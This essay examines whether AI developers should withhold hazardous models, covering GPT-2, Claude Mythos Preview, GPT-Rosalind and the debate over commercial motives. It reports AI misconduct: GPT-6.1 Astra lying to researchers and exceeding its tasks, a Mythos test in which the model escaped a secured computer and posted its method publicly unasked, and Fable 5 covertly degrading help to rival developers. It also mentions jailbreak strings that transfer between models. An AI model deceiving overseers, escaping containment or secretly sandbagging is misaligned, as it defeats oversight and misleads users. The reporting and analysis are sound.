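# Whether AI developers should withhold models with hazardous capabilities

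## What withholding a model means, and how the practice began

Withholding, or non-publication, is a developer's decision not to give the general public access to a finished AI model, or to a finding made with one, whether for a few weeks or permanently. Developers withhold models and findings for many reasons, including to protect trade secrets, but danger is the reason that has caused the most argument. Some models have a hazardous capability, meaning a skill that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted against its developer's wishes. Examples include breaking into computer systems and helping to design a pathogen.

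In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI held back a text generator called GPT-2, then published it in full nine months later after finding little sign of harm. For some years afterwards most developers preferred to release their models with safeguards to stop them giving dangerous help. These included training models to refuse, running classifiers (smaller programs that detect and block harmful requests), and banning accounts. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic again began to keep some of their strongest models from the public. Deciding whether to withhold a model is hard partly because many of the skills in question are dual-use, or useful for both protection and attack. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software could help a thief exploit them or help the bank fix them.

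### What there is to keep back

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Everyone else can use the model only through someone who runs it. The weights are therefore the most consequential of the many things a developer can publish.

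Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the parts of an AI system that a developer can release into the model itself, the components that let outsiders analyse its risks, and the components that let them build a copy. Access to the model can mean having the weights or only permission to send it questions, free or for a fee. Risk analysis draws on the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Copying draws on the training code, the settings and a paper that explains the method. The categories overlap. A full training dataset, for example, would help an auditor look for dangerous material but would also help somebody rebuild the model.

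Developers can also withhold discoveries made with a model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not know about and for which no fix exists yet. Publishing a zero-day before the makers have fixed it helps even attackers who have never used the model that found it. A developer can therefore decide whether to publish a model's findings separately from whether to release the model.

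### From internal use to open weights

Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arranged the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale, drawing on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. Most later discussion of these options starts from this scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Early example | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
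| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | Larger versions or wider access, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only the steps still to come |
| Hosted | A website or app that runs on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which other people's software can query the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
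| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | No |

Staged release fits on the line a little awkwardly because it is a schedule, which a developer can combine with any kind of access. Gating, or choosing who gets access, is awkward to place for the same reason. Solaiman treats it as a separate choice that can apply to either an app or a download.

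Recent disputes depend on a smaller set of terms. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, including to build later models. The term "fully closed" can mislead, because a model that no outsider has heard of may be in heavy use inside the company. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses itself and those the public can use, and withholding tends to widen it. Limited release gives a model only to chosen outside organisations or vetted users. Public release makes it available to anyone who signs up or pays, usually with safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. From here on, a developer "withholds" a model when it stops at internal deployment or limited release.

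A single model can sit at two places on the range. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company launched one underlying model under two names on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic was therefore selling the model to the public while withholding the less guarded version.

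Releasing a model does not guarantee that people can use it. According to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), running even a compressed version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. This cost keeps casual misusers out for a while, but it is a weak barrier, partly because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The same paper notes that small distilled versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer.

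### Which steps a developer can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. On 12 June 2026, three days after the Fable 5 launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. In the log that Willison (2026) published, the model answers normally just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and returns an error at 6:59. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Much earlier, Meta had taken down the public demonstration of its science model Galactica within three days because users had pointed out how readily it could produce disinformation.

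Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can neither recall them nor see how people use them. Restricting downloads to approved researchers helps somewhat, but Solaiman considers it unreliable as a technical control because those researchers can share the file. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after twelve days.

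Even hosted access cannot be fully reversed, because users keep the outputs they have saved after the service shuts down, and a competitor may already have used them for distillation. A published method is as permanent as a published file, though slower to exploit, because a capable team can follow it to train its own model. The reversible choices are therefore mostly the cautious ones, since a developer that withholds a model today can still release it next month.

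### The hazards behind recent decisions

The best-known decision of 2026 concerned misuse in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model highly skilled at exploiting software flaws, to give defenders more time to harden their systems.

OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other life-science research, to organisations that pass a review. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) cites the need for safeguards against biological misuse. In one test, the model predicted how sequences of RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions within cells, would function, and the best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. This ability is useful for designing therapies, but Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also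 reported researchers' warnings that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. In September 2026, OpenAI extended eligibility from the United States to the rest of the world but kept the review.

The remaining hazard is a model's own misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report, the model disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but such behaviour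 would be hardest to catch when a model works that way. Vetting customers does little about this hazard, since an honest customer can trigger it by giving the model an ordinary job.

### GPT-2

The precedent for withholding a model came from a far weaker system, OpenAI's GPT-2. It learned from 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word, so it could continue any passage a user gave it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, reported that some samples stayed coherent for a page or more and that about half the attempts on familiar subjects were reasonable. The model also made errors, such as sometimes describing fires burning under water.

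OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, some code for generating text, and the smallest version of the model, with 124 million parameters. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages (which trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first while the field discussed what to do. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

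Some researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), published six months later. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

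The most detailed criticism came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised how it had done so. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and had let a few journalists try the full model but not academics, so alarming headlines appeared before researchers could check the claims. EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where it means telling a software maker about a flaw and waiting for the repair before publishing. Fake news has no equivalent maker to notify or repair to wait for, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF also feared that private laboratories would use the decision to justify publishing less, and it doubted that any single organisation could judge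 the effects of its own work objectively.

In May 2019, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and gave selected partners access to the larger versions. It called this approach staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time to study the effects at each step. It justified the May release partly by noting that many others could already train a model about as good. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other tools. By August, when it released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published one replication, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI released the full model in November. Readers in a Cornell University survey had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out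 of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead.

The follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), describes what OpenAI found when it monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. People there discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that they had written any code to do it, and they seemed to understand little of the technology. The report attributes their interest to press coverage of GPT-2's launch, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the attention it was meant to guard against. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did show that misuse was possible, by further training GPT-2 on extremist writing until it produced consistent propaganda.

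The scarcity of observed misuse in 2019 is decent evidence that GPT-2 did not set off a wave of amateur abuse, but we can infer little from it about a more capable model. Although public forums show what amateurs are doing, Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups, the most likely to have both the means and the motive, are very hard to observe, and that several governments had experimented with language models. GPT-2 also still needed a person to pick out its better outputs.

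### Limited release in 2026

In April 2026 alone, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three models that the general public could not use: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-Rosalind and GPT-5.4-Cyber. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Currier, 2026) reproduces the *TIME* article that called this a new trend. According to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI later planned to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of business customers at the Trump administration's request. Whether hazardous capabilities will push careful developers to withhold their models is a separate question from whether they should. A company might withhold a model for reasons that have little to do with safety, and competition might lead another to release one that it should have withheld.

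## The case for withholding hazardous models

The argument that a developer should sometimes withhold a model has five premises:

1. General improvements in coding and reasoning bring dangerous skills that nobody set out to train.
2. Those skills are dual-use, and developers cannot easily remove them without losing useful ones.
3. When millions of people can use a model, the most harmful user may matter more than the typical one.
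4. Safeguards sometimes fail.
5. A delay before public release gives defenders time to act first.

If all five hold for a particular model, releasing it immediately causes harm that a later release would avoid. The argument supports a delay more directly than permanent secrecy, because giving defenders a head start matters only if attackers will eventually get the model or one like it.

### Earlier versions of the argument

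Parts of the argument predate the models it now concerns. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers published their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they could. He thought it mostly would be in the near term, since openness spreads useful techniques at little cost. He worried about openness in the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI.

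Bostrom worried that openness would remove a leading developer's option to pause. If making a finished system controllable takes another six months, a developer that is far ahead can take the time to do it. If everybody has the same algorithms, though, many teams will be close behind, and at least one will probably press on without doing the safety work. Bostrom also worried that some technologies might favour attack over defence. In his example, engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. With enough independent actors, somebody would eventually release the organism, perhaps by accident or as part of a blackmail attempt, and each new actor with the technology would raise that risk.

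Bostrom also saw drawbacks to secrecy. He suggested that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. Outside scrutiny may therefore help safety research more than it helps capabilities research. Openness also makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. He judged each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, while sharing code and science could be harmful late in the AI race.

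His point about attack and defence applies fairly well to who should be able to use a finished model, because that point depends on how many people have access to a dangerous capability. His point about pausing applies less well. Customers who query a hosted model do not receive its code, although a rival can still learn something from the answers through distillation.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to release with open weights, "at least initially". They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. But they stressed that open-weight releases are irreversible and that the safeguards are easy to remove. A user could disable Stable Diffusion's content filter,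 for example, by deleting a single line of code.

Seger and colleagues recommended hosted access and staged release as safer ways to get many of the benefits of openness, so they were arguing against open weights for certain models, not against public release in general. Anthropic's 2026 case for withholding Claude Mythos Preview goes further, because it implies that even a hosted model can be too dangerous to offer to everyone until better safeguards exist.

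### How well the premises hold

Mythos Preview is good evidence that dangerous skills can emerge without anyone training for them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the model's limited release. This is plausible, since finding a security flaw largely consists of reading code closely and working out what it will do in unusual circumstances. A company that wants to build a better programming assistant cannot simply leave that ability out. It may also learn the extent of the ability only after release. Seger and colleagues note that users sometimes draw new abilities out of a model many months later, for instance through clever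 prompting.

The link between general ability and danger looks weaker in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Mythos Preview describes a large jump in coding ability over earlier models. Yet Anthropic judged that the model could not significantly help expert-backed teams create new biological or chemical weapons with the potential to do far more damage than COVID-19. Experts who tested it found it very good at pulling together published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. A developer therefore has to test for each hazardous capability separately rather than infer one from another.

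Anthropic's misuse monitoring for Mythos Preview illustrates the dual-use premise by sorting worrying requests into three categories. Requests for help with computer worms and the like almost never have an innocent purpose, and Anthropic prohibits them. Writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, has some legitimate uses but could cause serious harm. Looking for flaws is usually innocent. Anthropic did not automatically block any of these requests for its vetted partners, so that defenders could work freely. For public models with strong cyber skills, it planned to block the prohibited requests and many or most requests for exploits. Such blocks stop some defenders as well as attackers.

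Developers mostly leave a model's hacking ability in place and try to restrict its use. Removing the ability altogether would probably be harder. If it comes from general skill at coding and reasoning, training that weakened it would likely weaken that general skill too.

However, a dual-use skill is not by itself a reason to withhold a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, noted that AI could significantly strengthen cyber defence as well as threaten it, according to The Decoder. Withholding such a model from the public also keeps it from most defenders.

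The premise about the most harmful user is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that each of *n* users has the same small chance *p* of causing a disaster with a model, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one user causes a disaster is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm with a model, a limited release to 50 users carries a risk of about 0.005%, and a public release to a million users carries a risk of about 63%. These numbers are illustrative. Real users differ, and most would never attempt anything harmful. Many of those who would try lack the money, patience or skills they would need. But Seger and colleagues point out that one critical flaw could be enough to disrupt important infrastructure, and an attacker might need only a few queries to find it.

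How much the worst user matters also depends on whether other people can contain the damage. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against AI misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom quotes this remark and grants that openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI. Musk's approach seems reasonable where well-meaning users can easily block an attack or repair its effects. It looks much worse for a threat like a contagious pathogen, where one attacker can do more harm than many defenders can undo.

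Safeguards reduce *p*. In the million-user example, reducing each user's chance of causing a disaster by 99% would cut the overall risk from 63% to about 1%. Withholding should therefore be compared with a public release that has safeguards. But the calculation overstates the benefit of safeguards, because attackers can try repeatedly and can share what works. Once somebody publishes a way around a safeguard, everyone else can use it, so users' chances are no longer independent. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used open-weight models to generate strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

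Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, according to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI. The hacker used a much weaker model than Mythos Preview.

Whether a delay helps defenders depends on the type of hazard. Seger and colleagues borrow a set of considerations from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. The considerations are how likely each side is to get the knowledge anyway, how well each can apply it, how many people will work on a defence, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These favour defenders of ordinary software, because its makers can usually fix a flaw completely and distribute the fix as an automatic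 update. They are less favourable to defenders in biology. Governments could use a delay to improve disease surveillance or vaccine production, but this would probably take far longer than fixing software, and the protection would be less complete.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic researchers (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026), predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. If this is right, a single company that withholds such a model can influence whether defenders get the capability before attackers do, but it cannot keep the capability from attackers for long.

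### Weighing the value of a delay

Even if all five premises hold, a delay might cost more than it is worth. To judge this, we need to compare a delay with the best alternative, which will usually be an immediate public release with safeguards. The net value *V* of withholding a model for a period *t* is:

*V(t)* = *M(t)* + *D(t)* − *B(t)* − *G(t)*

- *M* is the marginal misuse harm averted during the delay. It leaves out harm that safeguards would have prevented and harm that attackers could have done with other tools. For a model that misbehaves on its own, *M* should also include the accidents that ordinary users would have had.
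- *D* is the later harm averted because defenders used the delay to prepare.
- *B* is the benefit that users lose while they wait. It includes the security work of all the defenders who do not have access.
- *G* is the risk added by a wider internal-public gap. A company may come to rely on a powerful model that few outsiders can examine, for example, and may use it to build even more powerful ones.

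All four terms depend on how long the delay lasts, and they are unlikely to grow at the same rate. Defenders might fix the worst flaws in the first few weeks, after which each additional week would add less to *D*. *M* stops growing once a rival releases a comparable model, because attackers can then use that one instead. *B* keeps growing, and *G* may grow faster as the developer builds new systems with the withheld model. The developer should end the delay when another week would add more to *B* and *G* together than to *M* and *D*. Withholding a model for two months could therefore be justified even if withholding it for a year would not be.

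Nobody can currently measure these quantities with much precision or express them in a common unit, but comparing them still helps locate disagreements. People who think developers exaggerate the danger believe that *M* is small, and people who worry about what happens inside AI companies believe that *G* is large. Disputes about how quickly defenders can repair software are disputes about *D*. Better safeguards would reduce *M* by making public release safer, and giving access to more vetted users would reduce *B*. Another problem is that the estimates currently usually come from the developer, which has the best information about its model but also a financial interest in the result.

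### The Claude Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic had concerns about Mythos Preview before it finished training the model. Early signs suggested that the model would be very capable in general, so Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of its behaviour before allowing widespread use by staff. This was the first time Anthropic had held such a review, and it wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

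Tests then showed that the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and write working exploits for them with little or no human help. To use a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, and often has to combine several flaws to get past a system's layers of defence. Cheng and colleagues say that the model's ability to build complete attacks concerned Anthropic most and was one of the main reasons for the limited release. Among outside evaluators, the AI Security Institute found the model to be a step up from earlier ones, and the research group Epoch AI called it a major advance in exploit development.

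Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme through which partners would use it to secure their software. The model had found thousands of zero-days. Besides the old OpenBSD flaw, they included a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated testing tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

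Understanding AI reported that 99% of the flaws were still unfixed at the time of the announcement. It also reported that 1,000 runs of the model on OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, turned up several flaws and cost only $20,000 in computing. Well-funded hackers could already break into most systems, but skilled people are expensive and many targets were not worth the effort. A cheap substitute for those people could make far more targets worth attacking.

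Anthropic's eleven launch partners were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms of access limited use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers and small teams maintain software that much larger companies depend on.

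Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required it to withhold the model. Its assessment under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It dealt with cyber skills separately. Anthropic therefore withheld the model at its own discretion, which suggests that the company will sometimes be more cautious than its rules require. But there was no published threshold that outsiders could use to predict such a decision, or that committed Anthropic to making the same one again.

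The model's own behaviour was a further concern, though Anthropic attributed the decision largely to its cyber skills. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because people would trust it with harder work and supervise it less. In one test, researchers asked an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and message the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Understanding AI suggests that ordinary users might trigger such behaviour by accident, especially when they let a model run programs on their own machines.

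Anthropic publicly argued for withholding the model mainly on the basis of *M* and *D*, and both seem to support a short delay strongly. Almost all of the flaws were still unpatched, and many of the organisations that could fix them were among the partners. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control the most dangerous capabilities, so a well-guarded public release, which would be the fair comparison, was not yet an option. However, the public went without an unusually capable general model, and Anthropic's staff were using it widely with less supervision than they had given earlier models.

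Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy models of the same class safely. It intended to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards, nine weeks after the announcement.

### Whether developers will withhold more models

Mythos Preview shows that a developer may act on the argument, but a prediction that withholding will become normal needs broader evidence. One source is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that could meaningfully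 speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public deployment, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company.

The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting internal use was that releasing a model would help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 10, since a company cannot use the same processors to serve customers and run its own research. Security or the spread of capabilities came up in only six, and this category included the fear that rivals would copy the model through distillation. Most of the support for the prediction therefore came from commercial considerations that would apply even to a harmless model.

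Interviewees also gave reasons to expect public release. In ten interviews, people cited the need for revenue and investment, and in seven they said a government might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. One startup founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because holding a model back is expensive and companies have to keep showing investors that revenue is growing. One doctoral student expected companies to do both, keeping their largest models internal and selling cheaper models distilled from them.

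This study is too small for its exact percentages to mean much. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found some participants through personal connections and recommendations. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into categories, and one author identified the themes without a second person to check them. The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. The interviews took place before the events of 2026 and concerned models useful for AI research, which may not be dangerous to the public.

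In *AI employees sound alarm*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. People at both companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

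The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how senior they are, how much they know first-hand or how typical their views are of the two companies. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, the companies' replies make the sources' general account more credible. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back" even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

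The employees' main concern differs from the one that led to Project Glasswing. A developer worried about misuse can restrict a model to trustworthy people and give defenders time to repair their software. Trustworthy users are not enough if nobody can control the model, and the benefit of a delay then depends on whether researchers find better methods of control in the meantime. In that case, keeping the model for internal use might protect the public from some accidents but leave the company exposed to others.

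Outsiders will often find it difficult to tell why a company withheld a model. Mythos Preview was expensive to run at a time when Anthropic was short of computing power, and Understanding AI suggests that the company may also have wanted to protect its lead over competitors. These motives are compatible with a sincere concern about safety, but each would lead to different behaviour. A company mainly short of computing power would probably release the model once it had more, while one mainly protecting a lead would probably try to keep rivals out, and one mainly worried about misuse would probably give defenders access even if they were rivals. Anthropic did admit Google and Microsoft to Project Glasswing, which is some evidence for the safety explanation, but it is fairly weak because the terms of access restricted both companies to cybersecurity work and so limited how much they could gain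 as competitors.

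## The objection that withholding serves the developer

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview brought Anthropic extensive publicity, kept a valuable model from most of its competitors, and gave some of the world's largest companies a reason to work with Anthropic. Critics suspect that benefits like these explain such decisions better than danger does. They make several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, a developer might exaggerate a danger to attract customers without being short of computing power. Some claims concern how withholding affects other people, which would matter even if the developer were sincere.

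### Danger as advertising

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, he called Anthropic's April announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He was judging the model by a single scan of his own code, and he acknowledged that it might do much better on other software.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar charge. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he accepted that some of the safety concerns were real but thought "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI to itself. He compared Anthropic to somebody who builds a bomb and then offers to sell its potential victims a shelter for $100 million. The comparison only partly fits, because Anthropic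 set a price for using the model but also promised its partners up to $100 million in credits. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* applies the same suspicion to OpenAI. When a government asks the company to limit access to GPT-5.6, customers may conclude that the model is extraordinary.

Critics are also suspicious of the timing. In April, Fortune (2026) was already asking what withholding Mythos Preview would mean for Anthropic's expected public share offering. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $30 billion a year. By May it had passed $47 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, which also reported that the company released Fable 5 about a week after confidentially filing for the offering. Withholding Mythos Preview evidently did not ruin Anthropic's business, but this doesn't show that withholding helped, because Anthropic was selling other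 models throughout and nobody knows what it would have earned by selling Mythos Preview to everybody.

If Anthropic thought danger attracted investors, it would presumably have emphasized danger in its prospectus. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, argues that Anthropic had risked little by talking about existential risk for five years and that doing so had helped it stand out from competitors, whereas a company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus. Anthropic repeated the warning in its October 2026 filing, which mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because companies often list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the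 company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect fear to attract investors, though fear might still attract customers or recruits.

### Lost revenue and scarce computing power

One reply is that a company interested only in money would have sold the model. This reply is weaker if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve many customers, because it then gave up less revenue. Mythos Preview was very expensive to run, and Understanding AI put its price at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens. If a company's processors are already busy, serving a new model to the public means serving less of something else, so withholding the new model costs it little.

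Fable 5 cost less than half as much, at $10 and $50. Anthropic still included it in ordinary subscriptions for only the first two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay separately for their use until the company had enough capacity. A critic could say that Anthropic released the model once it could afford to. But Anthropic also finished its new safeguards during the same nine weeks, so the timing is consistent with either cost or safety as the reason for the delay.

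Claude Mythos 5, the less guarded version of Fable 5, is a better test. It costs the same as Fable 5, but Anthropic sells it only to vetted users. Scarce computing power may well have contributed to the decision in April, but it cannot explain why the company still refuses to sell this version to customers who can buy the guarded one.

Commercial pressure can also push a company towards wider access. Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* that Anthropic had loosened its safeguards after customers complained about refusals. Anthropic said that its updated models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interventions over cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was also preparing to sell shares, announced at the same time that it would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities of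 its Astra model to trusted testers. The two companies had the same financial incentive but were moving in opposite directions, so a planned share sale does little to explain either decision.

### Protection from copying

Distillation gives developers a clearer commercial reason to limit access. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson writes that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, while other developers, mainly in China, distil them into free alternatives. AIChief, an AI news site, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have worked together to identify and block distillers. It adds that selective release gives the companies something special to sell to large businesses.

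Anthropic says it blocks distillation because somebody could release the copies without adequate safeguards. This is compatible with the commercial reason, since an unguarded copy of Mythos would harm both Anthropic's sales and other people's security. However, a developer worried only about copying could release its model with protections against distillation, and would need to withhold it only if those did not work. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, passes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

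Thompson was also suspicious of a new rule, introduced with Fable 5, that Anthropic would keep all business customers' traffic on its strongest models for 30 days to help it detect attacks. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but Thompson expected it to do so eventually because records of real use are valuable for improving models. According to Axios, Anthropic later introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data, which so far counts against his prediction.

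### The hidden limit on Fable 5

Anthropic's treatment of rival AI developers gives the critics better evidence. In the 319-page system card for Fable 5, the company disclosed that it would deliberately make the model perform worse when people asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building large-scale training systems or designing AI chips. Users would not know when this happened. According to the original wording, reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic might change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its parameters. It expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its launch announcement described the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, but not this one.

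Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from a foreign-policy think tank, describes the hidden limit as a safeguard against distillation, but Anthropic's own text lists that safeguard among the ones users could see. The distinction matters because a limit on distillation stops people from copying Claude, whereas the hidden limit also withheld help from people building their own models without copying anything.

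*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected critics' reactions to the policy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that it greatly strengthened the case that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Some critics usually sided with Anthropic on safety, and at least one had worked there.

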